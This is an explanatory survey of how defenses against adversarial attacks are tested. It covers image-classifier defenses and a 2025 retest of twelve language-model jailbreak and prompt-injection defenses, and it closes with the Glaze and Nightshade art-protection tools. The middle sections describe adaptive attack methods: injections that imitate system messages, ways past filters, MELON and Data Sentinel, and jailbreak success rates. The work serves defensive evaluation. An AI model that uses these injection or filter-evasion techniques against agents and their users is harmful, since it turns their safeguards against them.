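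Another defense, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to obfuscate the gradient. It kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to an image caused sudden jumps in the output. Its developers tested it with adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the model, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near each image, which smoothed out the jumps.

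The table gives results from the 2018 and 2020 studies. All are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8/255 per pixel, except those for random resizing, which are for the larger ImageNet photographs.

| Defense | Retested | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding* | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
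| k-Winners-Take-All* | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net* | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Classifier with a detector for each label | 2020 | 30% | 11% |

\* Combined with adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly.

So attacking one's own defense is necessary but may not be enough. The attacks that worked were simpler than those the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that no fixed tool can automate this work, because for any given attack someone can build a fragile defense that stops it. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, had been run on four of the same defenses and only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

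### Sabre

Sabre, the defense whose missing fix Carlini complained about in 2024, filters an image before classifying it. IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, had accepted it that year. Its developers claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

Some of the results reported for a defense at IEEE S&P 2024 could not be right. Its developers reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As Carlini explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), such an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square. A classifier choosing among ten digits then cannot do better than 10%. The developers replied that the argument was sound in theory, but that no attack was guaranteed to find such changes.

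The main fault was in the code used to test the defense. The developers had used BPDA to replace the gradient of Sabre's filter with a crude estimate, even though the real gradient was usable. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, removed BPDA by changing one line. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 0%. On MNIST it fell below 5%, and then to 0% when he ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 7.

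The developers accepted this result and added a rounding step that their paper had not mentioned. They had tried to give the rounding a usable gradient, but a bug made the gradient point away from the adversarial examples. Carlini fixed the bug with another one-line change. His attack then succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, though against a model he had trained himself using the developers' code. On MNIST it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 13% in a 2017 study of rounding alone.

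In late May 2024 the developers released a third version, along with a trained CIFAR-10 model. This version rounded pixels in a way that made the gradient zero, so PGD made no progress and accuracy appeared to be 90%. When Carlini turned off the rounding to search for adversarial examples and turned it back on to test them, accuracy fell to 0%. A fourth version in June had no rounding, but PGD somehow made the model more accurate. Carlini added a minus sign to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 4%. The developers did not check the examples he sent them from this attack.

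Sabre's developers had written in their paper that the defense was "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks". They told Carlini that by adaptive attacks they meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the paper's scope and left them for future work, but did not refuse on ethical grounds to build them. The missing work was small, since even the original attack code broke the defense once it ran properly.

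*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a later defense that, like Sabre, appeared robust only because standard attacks could not follow its gradients. Two existing tests would have given strong evidence of this. One plots how the model's error changes as the image changes, and for this defense it produced a surface covered in spikes.

### Why developers seldom break their own defenses

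Someone who spends six months on a defense has little to gain from breaking it. Carlini observed in 2020 that conferences rarely accept negative results, so a developer who breaks their own defense may have nothing to publish. He did not think people deliberately ran bad tests, but good attacks take time and reviewers often do not ask for them. Each of the main AI conferences was then receiving 50 to 100 defenses, more than the few qualified reviewers could check. Carlini also thought reviewers favored sweeping claims over modest ones that were more likely to be true.

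If only defenses that pass their developers' tests get published, the literature can fill with weakly tested defenses even when everyone is honest. Suppose 100 fragile defenses are split evenly between developers who run a strong adaptive test, which 10% of fragile defenses pass, and developers who run a static test, which 90% pass. The first group would publish 5 fragile defenses and the second would publish 45.

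Outsiders also have little incentive to build adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note that researchers typically do not consider breaking a single defense worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. In 2024 Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defense to appear at a top security conference before he did. He had spent nearly a quarter of his life on this work and was surprised that dozens of people were not racing to do it.

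Old research code is another obstacle. While assembling defenses for AI agents to attack, Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 211 suitably varied papers with public code. They spent a few hours on each and got the defenses from only 46 running. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The researchers do not blame the original developers for this. Their best agent broke 21% of the real defenses, but that result is from March 2025 and is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

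### What survived

Two of the nine defenses in the 2018 study held up, and both used adversarial training. The developer attacks the model during training, adds the correct labels to the resulting adversarial examples, and trains the model on them. In the best-known version, the training process looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

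The inner part is the worst-case loss from the definition of robustness, taken over changes $\delta$ that move no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Finding the exact worst case is impractical, so the developer approximates it with PGD.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) explains why adversarial training might protect against attacks that nobody has tried. Almost all practical methods for optimizing neural networks rely on gradients, so a model that resists a strong gradient-based attack should resist a wide range of others, as the paper's experiments suggested. The developers also checked for the warning signs of obfuscated gradients and made modest claims, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not disprove. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the model was 47% accurate when attacks could change each pixel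 by up to 0.031. The other surviving defense was only about 15% accurate, even with a limit half as large.

Adversarial training works only as well as the attack used in it. Thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net were each less robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training was alone. The defenses weakened the attacks used in training, so the models never learned to resist strong ones. This is a problem for a strict defense-only norm, because adversarial training, the most durable defense of the period, requires developers to attack their model throughout training. They could use published attacks, but would still have to make sure that those attacks worked against their model.

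A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel gets only limited protection against changes measured in other ways, such as large changes to a few pixels, and it makes more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with undefended models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 75.28% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The best undefended model classified 99.5% of ordinary images correctly, so the robust model made about thirteen times as many errors on them.

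On ImageNet, 30 robust models averaged 73.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack, even though the perturbation limit was only 4/255. The best undefended model scored 91% on ordinary images, 17.9 percentage points above the robust models' average. Part of this gap comes from comparing older or smaller designs with the best available. When Bunzel compared the robust models with undefended ones of the same or similar design, the average gap fell to 8.5 points.

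These leaderboard scores come from AutoAttack, so a tailored attack might lower them. Still, 75.28% is a large improvement on 47% in 2018, and adversarial training is less likely than most defenses to produce misleading results in gradient-based tests. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (*Position*, 2025; appeared at a 2026 conference) describe robustness to small pixel changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

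## Twelve language-model defenses retested in 2025

By 2020, most developers of image-classifier defenses were at least trying to break their own work. Developers of language-model defenses later often tested them with fixed lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defense. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations judged this worse than image-classifier testing a decade earlier. To support this, they attacked twelve recent defenses, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injections. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, accepted the work for 2026.

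The defenses belong to four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting adds markers that help the model tell the user's instructions from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. RPO adds wording that an optimization program selected because it resisted known attacks.
- **Training on known attacks.** The developers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign adjusted a model's parameters using examples of attacks.
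- **Filters.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate models that look for attacks and block what they flag.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as one loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the way they generate the next batch. In symbols, the attacker is looking for

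$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \; S(D(p)),$$

where $D(p)$ is the defended system's response to input $p$ and $S$ is the score. PGD does the same with pixels. Since gradients are a poor guide for text, Nasr and colleagues used a gradient-based attack on only one defense, RPO.

The other automated attacks used language models as attackers. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking model made five attempts per session and saw the response and score after each. Training then made its high-scoring attempts more likely. The model also received the section of the original paper explaining how the defense worked. In the search version, one model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per target. The search needed grades because a pass or fail result doesn't show whether an attempt nearly worked.

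Scores can also mislead attackers. Against StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it, which showed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

The table shows results on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles email, calendars and messages, and some of the material it reads contains injections. The static test used a standard injection template. Each defense protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

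| Defense | Family | Success in static test | Success of search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign* | Training | 2% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
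| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 58% |

\* The static figure is the one its developers reported.

Even in the static test, Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor were barely better than no defense. Nasr and colleagues mention static attack success rates as low as 1% for the prompting defenses, but that figure comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the template. The static test was most misleading about MetaSecAlign, PIGuard and MELON, which had seemed the strongest.

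On other benchmarks, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

### Why each family failed

Prompting defenses depend on the model following the developer's extra instructions while it reads the attacker's text. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so successful attacks presented the malicious action as a required step in that task. A model following the reminder could then carry out the malicious action as part of the task.

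Training on known attacks did not prepare models for unfamiliar ones. Most successful attacks on these training-based defenses imitated system-level messages, which models tend to treat as authoritative. Nasr and colleagues compare the defenses to early adversarial training of image classifiers, which failed when developers used a fixed set of altered images and worked better when they generated new attacks throughout training.

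Training against a live attacker may not be enough if the attacker keeps using the same attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained a small model on injections from an automated attacker rewarded only for success. The attacker settled on two templates. The trained model resisted those better, but a family of injections it had not seen in training succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

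Filters classify text with little information about its context. Many injections that got through read like routine office notes about logging a change or confirming a request, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block real notes. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four filters, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it switched on, compared with 74% without it.

Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it, and the system flags the text. The attack used text that didn't stop the detector from repeating the key but redefined the user's task, so that a request to judge the mood of a passage became a request to identify spam.

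MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from the outside material. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. When the attack used full details of the design, it generated injections meant to apply only to the first run and succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped some attacks, but not most.

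He and colleagues argue that all four families of defenses fail for the same reason. The defenses check whether outside text looks or behaves like a known injection, and the attacker controls that text. The researchers suggest checking instead whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite.

### Weak and strong adaptive tests

Data Sentinel's developers trained their detector against a simulated attacker, then tested it with handmade adaptive attacks and GCG, an existing program that uses gradients to optimize attack text. The detector caught almost all of these attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack also did badly at first, and anyone who stopped it early would have concluded, like the developers, that the defense worked. Midway through training, the attack found a few inputs that partly worked, then improved rapidly. By the end, it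 could make the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) had measured how much tailoring an attack to a defense matters. The study tested eight defenses on two agents built from small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, using 100 cases in which an injection tries to harm the user or steal data. The attacker had white-box access and, to get past a detector, added a penalty for being caught, as Carlini and Wagner had done with image detectors. One detector caught 61% of ordinary injections, but only 1% of tailored ones against the Vicuna agent and 10% against the Llama agent.

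Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense that Zhan and colleagues tested. With no defense, ordinary injections had succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. The adaptive attacks also added optimized text that the ordinary injections lacked, so the higher rate for Llama does not show that the defenses made it more vulnerable.

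A fairer comparison uses optimized text in both tests. Perplexity filtering, one of the defenses, rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. With the filter on, text optimized against an undefended Vicuna agent succeeded 24% of the time, while text optimized to get past the filter succeeded 76% of the time. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the first kind of test as non-adaptive and uses it as a starting point for evaluating defenses. A developer who runs a powerful optimizer against an undefended agent can easily mistake the result for an adaptive test.

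Attacks that adapt to the defense can also differ greatly in strength. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares several black-box attacks with the same budget. Against the defense DataFilter, the best earlier attack succeeded 5.7% of the time and AutoDojo's attack succeeded 33.4% of the time. Against another defense, Progent, the rates were much closer, at 5.1% and 7.7%.

Some developers now admit when their own attacks are uninformative. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting prompt injections, tested the method with an existing adaptive attack program. In most configurations, the program never succeeded even once, so it had nothing to learn from. The developers wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", left those runs out of their results, and limited their claim to static attacks. This is honest, but anyone choosing a defense still has to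 find out how it performs against a better attacker.

Other developers have published damaging results about their own work. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, independent researcher Munirathinam (2026) attacked one of his own injection detectors using knowledge of its internal scoring table. The detector had caught 19 of 20 attacks but now caught none. He also tailored 20 attacks to another of his detectors, which missed them all, though his full set of detectors caught all 20. Those attacks were designed to beat only one detector, so they provide little evidence of how the full set would perform against an attacker who targets all of it.

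### The human contest

A developer without much computing power can also test a defense by having people attack it. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense, but they still beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

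The search attack was also run on 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, while in each scenario at least one person succeeded. This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people could try a scenario and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

The defenses did not consistently lower the share of submissions that succeeded. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used extended reasoning, MELON reduced the share from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard protecting the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. PromptGuard probably did not make the model easier to fool. These percentages are hard to compare because participants differed in skill and could put more effort into some challenges than others.

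Nasr and colleagues advise academic developers to spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, since the developers know best where it is likely to be weak. They also recommend releasing the code and making the defense easy for others to try, which, like testing by hand, doesn't require a large budget.

### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, not at random, and used whichever attack they expected to work best on each. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of all language-model defenses is fragile. They also left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because injections could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

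The figures also can't be used to rank the twelve defenses, because Nasr and colleagues generally followed each developer's own test procedure. A 98% success rate at extracting harmful answers and a 96% success rate at hijacking an office agent measure different things. Results also depend on the underlying model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the static test recorded a 0% attack success rate with every defense and with none, so it could not distinguish between them. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and between 47% and 81% of the time against the defended versions. Spotlighting had the lowest rate, though it had given Gemini almost no protection. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not show this.

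The search attack rarely needed its full budget of 800 attempts, which weakens the common objection that real attackers have fewer resources than adaptive tests assume. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 queries against no defense, 14 against Spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard. Against filters, however, the attack also had access to the confidence score behind each decision, which a real attacker usually would not. A service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious inputs might turn the extra queries PIGuard required into real protection, but this would help less if attackers could practice on their own copy of the system.

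Filters remain useful against people who don't try very hard. Nasr and colleagues call them a useful but limited part of a broader defense. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the filter Llama Guard 3. Its two adaptive attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, rewrite prompts in response to the defended model's answers.

| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No defense | With Llama Guard 3 |
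|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 25.9% | 2.8% |
| Jailbreaks prepared in advance | 25.6% | 8.2% |
| X-Teaming (adaptive) | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (adaptive) | 98.0% | 97.9% |

A company worried mainly about casual misuse could reasonably install this filter, but the filter would give almost no protection against a determined attacker. The company could not learn this from the static results alone.

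Filters that do not rely on a language model's judgment may hold up better at narrow tasks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to make a model leak secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before it reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The test covered only one attacker and one kind of secret, and such code cannot easily recognize something as vague as a harmful answer.

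### Newer comparisons

He and colleagues repeated the comparison in June 2026 with seven of these defenses and six black-box adaptive attacks. For each defense, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rate averaged 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one.

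| Defense on Qwen3-4B | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The static column covers 420 cases and the adaptive column covers 40, which He and colleagues chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. This may explain some of the rise, but probably not PIGuard's, since the undefended model's figure rose by only 11 points. As in the 2025 study, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign looked best in the static test but lost much of their advantage under adaptive attacks.

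He and colleagues also built a defense called RETA. They trained a model on varied attacks and rewarded it for checking each action against the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded at most 7.5% of the time. This is encouraging, but 7.5% is three cases out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 20%. The developers also chose and ran the attacks themselves. RETA's training requires a strong attacker, as adversarial training does for image classifiers.

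Frontier models are harder to attack, but testing them with a single attempt can still make them look much safer than they are. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the AI conference ICML, set three models against one another in 21 scenarios. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see how the defending model had responded in earlier ones, while the defending model started afresh each round.

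| Defending model | Success in first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Success rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures. Results also varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a follow-up, attackers got Opus to reveal a protected password in 38 of 60 attempts, compared with 12 of 60 for Gemini. Gemini accepted forged reviewer scores for a paper in 47 of 60 attempts, while Opus never did.

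Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, and 67% worked again on the original target but only 12% worked on a different model. A developer who tests a new model with attacks collected from older ones may therefore mostly measure how poorly those attacks transfer.

An attacker with 15 rounds might succeed by learning from earlier attempts or simply by trying more often. In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers no record of their earlier attempts. Those attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers with a record won 13 of 36. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji got nearly the opposite result on the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026). Their attacker had ten attempts at each harmful request. Even when it was told only that it had failed, without seeing the model's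 replies, it defeated the undefended model on 70 of 100 requests. Attackers may need to learn from their failures only when the model is strong.

Bayoumi and colleagues tested their own defense, which adds warnings to every request and asks the model to review its own answer. On Qwen, the attack success rate was 9.7% in the static test and 45.0% when the attacker had ten attempts. With an independent 9.7% chance on each attempt, at least one of ten would succeed about 64% of the time, so some requests were probably much harder to get through than others. On the other model they tested, the stronger of two simpler defenses in the static test was the weaker one in the adaptive test. The attacker and target ran on a single consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the judge ran on a laptop, so cost is not a good reason to skip this kind of test for a small open model.

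An adaptive test can also go out of date when the model changes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% for a later point release. Much of Fable 5's apparent resistance to adaptive search came from the model declining to engage at all.

### The case for publishing the attacks

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could misuse their attack algorithm. They published their findings and methods anyway, including examples of successful inputs, because they thought withholding them would be more dangerous. They argue that without strong public tests, companies would keep deploying defenses that only appear to work, leaving real attackers to find the weaknesses.

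How persuasive this argument is depends on what attackers gained from the study. It relied on existing attack ideas and reports no completely new strategy among those its search attack found. Skilled attackers therefore probably learned little, though less skilled ones may have gained more from the description of how to automate attacks. Developers learned that defenses they might have been about to install could be beaten in a few dozen attempts.

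Zhan and colleagues made a similar argument when they released their code. They wrote that their techniques were simple adaptations of published methods and that any team trying to compromise an AI agent could eventually have discovered them. Bayoumi and colleagues were more cautious. They described their method and results publicly but share their code and collected attacks, 664 of which beat a defended model, only with researchers who ask.

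## Glaze and Nightshade, art-protection tools with closed code

Glaze and Nightshade are two free programs from the University of Chicago whose developers keep the code closed. Both make small changes to a picture before an artist posts it, so that AI models trained on the picture learn the wrong thing. By mid-2025 people had downloaded them almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

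### What the tools do to a picture

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt into a picture. A forger can imitate one artist by fine-tuning an openly released generator, which means training it a little further on that artist's work. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that as few as 20 pictures are enough and training takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user made a model that imitated the American artist Hollie Mengert and shared it online for free.

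Glaze targets the feature extractor, the part of a generator that converts a picture into numbers representing its content and style. The program picks a style unlike the artist's and makes a copy of the picture in that style. It then searches for a small change $\delta$ that makes the original look like the copy to the model:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x+\delta,\, x) < p.$$

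Here $x$ is the picture, $\Omega(x,T)$ is the copy in style $T$, and $\Phi$ is the feature extractor. The function $d$ estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and $p$ is the largest difference allowed. An altered charcoal portrait might look unchanged to a person while its extracted features resemble those of an abstract painting. A forger who trains a model on such pictures gets one that imitates the wrong style. Attackers use the same technique to fool image classifiers, but here the artist alters the image and the forger owns the model.

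Nightshade, the more aggressive tool, "poisons" training data so that a generator connects a prompt with the wrong kind of image. Earlier poisoning methods typically needed to control close to 20% of the training data, which is infeasible when a model learns from billions of pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that far fewer of those pictures relate to any one prompt, so a much smaller number of poisoned pictures can corrupt the model's output for that prompt.

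The same research also covers Mist, which works much like Glaze, and Anti-DreamBooth, which is designed to prevent fake pictures of real people and disrupts a different part of the generator.

Artists had good reasons to want such tools. Shan and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 people, nearly all of them artists, and 97% of the artists expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. More than 95% of the artists posted their work online. Of those, 53% had removed or reduced it or expected to, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers.

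### What the developers tested and what they withheld

The Glaze Project says it made the program free "but not open source, so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". The team did publish the general method, including the formula above, and tested several countermeasures itself. In these tests, Shan and colleagues assumed the forger had white-box access to the feature extractor and the protection algorithm. They asked artists whether Glaze had prevented a successful imitation.

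| Developers' test of Glaze | Ratings that called the protection successful |
|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 93.3% |
| Forger's model has a different feature extractor | over 90.2% |
| Three quarters of the artist's pictures are unprotected | 87.2% |
| Forger adds noise or compresses the pictures | over 87.4% |
| Forger also cleans up the resulting images | over 85.3% |
| Forger trains the model to ignore Glaze | over 88.7% |

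This is far more testing than many developers of language-model defenses did, and some of it was adaptive. The last test in the table came from an earlier dispute about a tool that several of the same researchers had built.

### The facial-recognition precedent

In 2020 Shan and others at the University of Chicago presented Fawkes, which subtly alters photographs of a person's face so that a facial-recognition system trained on them fails to recognize that person. Another group followed with a similar tool, LowKey. In 2021 Evani Radiya-Dixit, Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr found a way to defeat both. As Shan and colleagues describe it, the attacker runs the protection tool on photographs of known people and adds the results, correctly labeled, to the training data. This makes the system better at recognizing people in altered photographs it has not seen.

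Radiya-Dixit and her coauthors also argued that people who protect their photographs are at a disadvantage because they must choose the protection before they post. An attacker can collect a photograph, wait, and then choose or design a training method that defeats its protection.

Shan and colleagues, who developed Glaze, cite this work when warning artists that Glaze is not permanent, but they expected it to be harder to defeat than Fawkes. A facial-recognition system only has to pick the right name, so it can succeed even if the protection still has some effect, whereas an image generator has to produce a good picture, which any remaining effect may spoil. In their test, training a model to ignore Glaze reduced Glaze's influence but also made the pictures worse. This is evidence that one countermeasure works poorly, but a forger could choose from many others.

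### The 2024 retest

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. The researchers again included Carlini and Tramèr, and the AI conference ICLR accepted the paper for 2025. The Glaze team could not share its code but did share the script it had used to fine-tune models in its own tests. The researchers therefore treated the public Windows program, version 1.1.1, as a black box.

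Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze protected pictures much less well than its developers had reported, even when they made no attempt to get around it. They had fine-tuned a model with an ordinary script from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models and code. The Glaze team's script produced worse imitations than this one even from unprotected pictures, so some of Glaze's apparent success may have come from testing it against a weak method of imitation. Hönig and colleagues suspect that the Glaze team's script did worse mainly because it used version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, although the Glaze paper named version 2.1.

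They then tried four countermeasures, mostly built from existing tools:

- adding random noise to the protected pictures;
- DiffPure, which uses a second image generator to clean them;
- IMPRESS++, a more complex method that needs white-box access to the generator;
- Noisy Upscaling, which adds noise and then applies an upscaler, a program that makes pictures larger and sharper.

Shan and colleagues had also tried upscaling, but combined it with compression, and Glaze had withstood the attack. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the flaws left by compression. It was much better at removing noise, because its developers had trained it on noisy pictures. As with several image-classifier defenses, Glaze's developers had tested a close variant of the attack that later succeeded.

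The study covered five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned models on 18 protected pictures and generated images from 10 prompts. Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each result with an image from a model trained on unprotected pictures. Five raters judged which image had better quality. In a separate study, the researchers collected five judgments of which image better matched the artist's style. A score of 50% means the raters had no overall preference, so the protection made no difference. A score near 0% means the protection worked very well. The table averages the scores for quality and style.

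| Forger's method | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 26.5% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Random noise | 32.5% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| IMPRESS++ | 31.6% | 34.5% | 30.4% |
| DiffPure | 34.8% | 36.6% | 28.8% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 40.5% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Best of the four for each image | 53.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

The bottom row is a little unfair to the tools because it compares the best of four images, chosen by human ratings, with a single image from the unprotected model. Scores above 50% therefore don't mean that protected pictures are better for training. But a real forger can also make several images and keep the best one.

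Hönig and colleagues measured a score of 26.5% with no countermeasure, but they calculate that the Glaze team's results imply at most 10%. The gap may be partly because the Glaze team asked artists to do the rating, and artists may notice flaws that other people miss. Hönig and colleagues wanted to use artists too, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits. The researchers argue that non-artists' opinions also matter, because artists can lose work to an imitation that satisfies customers.

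Protection also varied from artist to artist. When the researchers used Noisy Upscaling against Glaze, the quality score was 12% for one contemporary artist and 56% for Edward Hopper. Forgers generally did worst with artists the model imitated poorly even from unprotected pictures. The tools give artists no way to check how vulnerable they are.

### Glaze 2.1 and LightShed

Hönig and colleagues told the developers about their results before publishing them in June 2024. By then the Glaze team had released version 2.0. Hönig's group tested it on one cartoon-style artist's work, without repeating the user study, and Noisy Upscaling still produced almost perfect imitations. They got a similar result with a new version of Mist.

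In its reply, The Glaze Project agreed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It objected that Noisy Upscaling removes some of the artist's own detail along with the protection, particularly damaging faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures. Smooth, flat-colored art is more vulnerable, so a test on one cartoon-style artist is weak evidence of how well version 2.0 protects an oil painter. But the developers had advertised version 2.0 as a major improvement for cartoons.

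In its reply, the Glaze team promised to release Glaze 2.1 later the same day, with short-term changes to resist Noisy Upscaling. The team had at first tested these changes against its own version of the attack. Hönig and colleagues then sent their code, which produced better images. After testing against that code, the team still considered 2.1 stronger than earlier releases, but reported that the attack's effect varied widely and tended to be greater on anime and cartoons. It showed sample pictures but gave no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much better the new version was.

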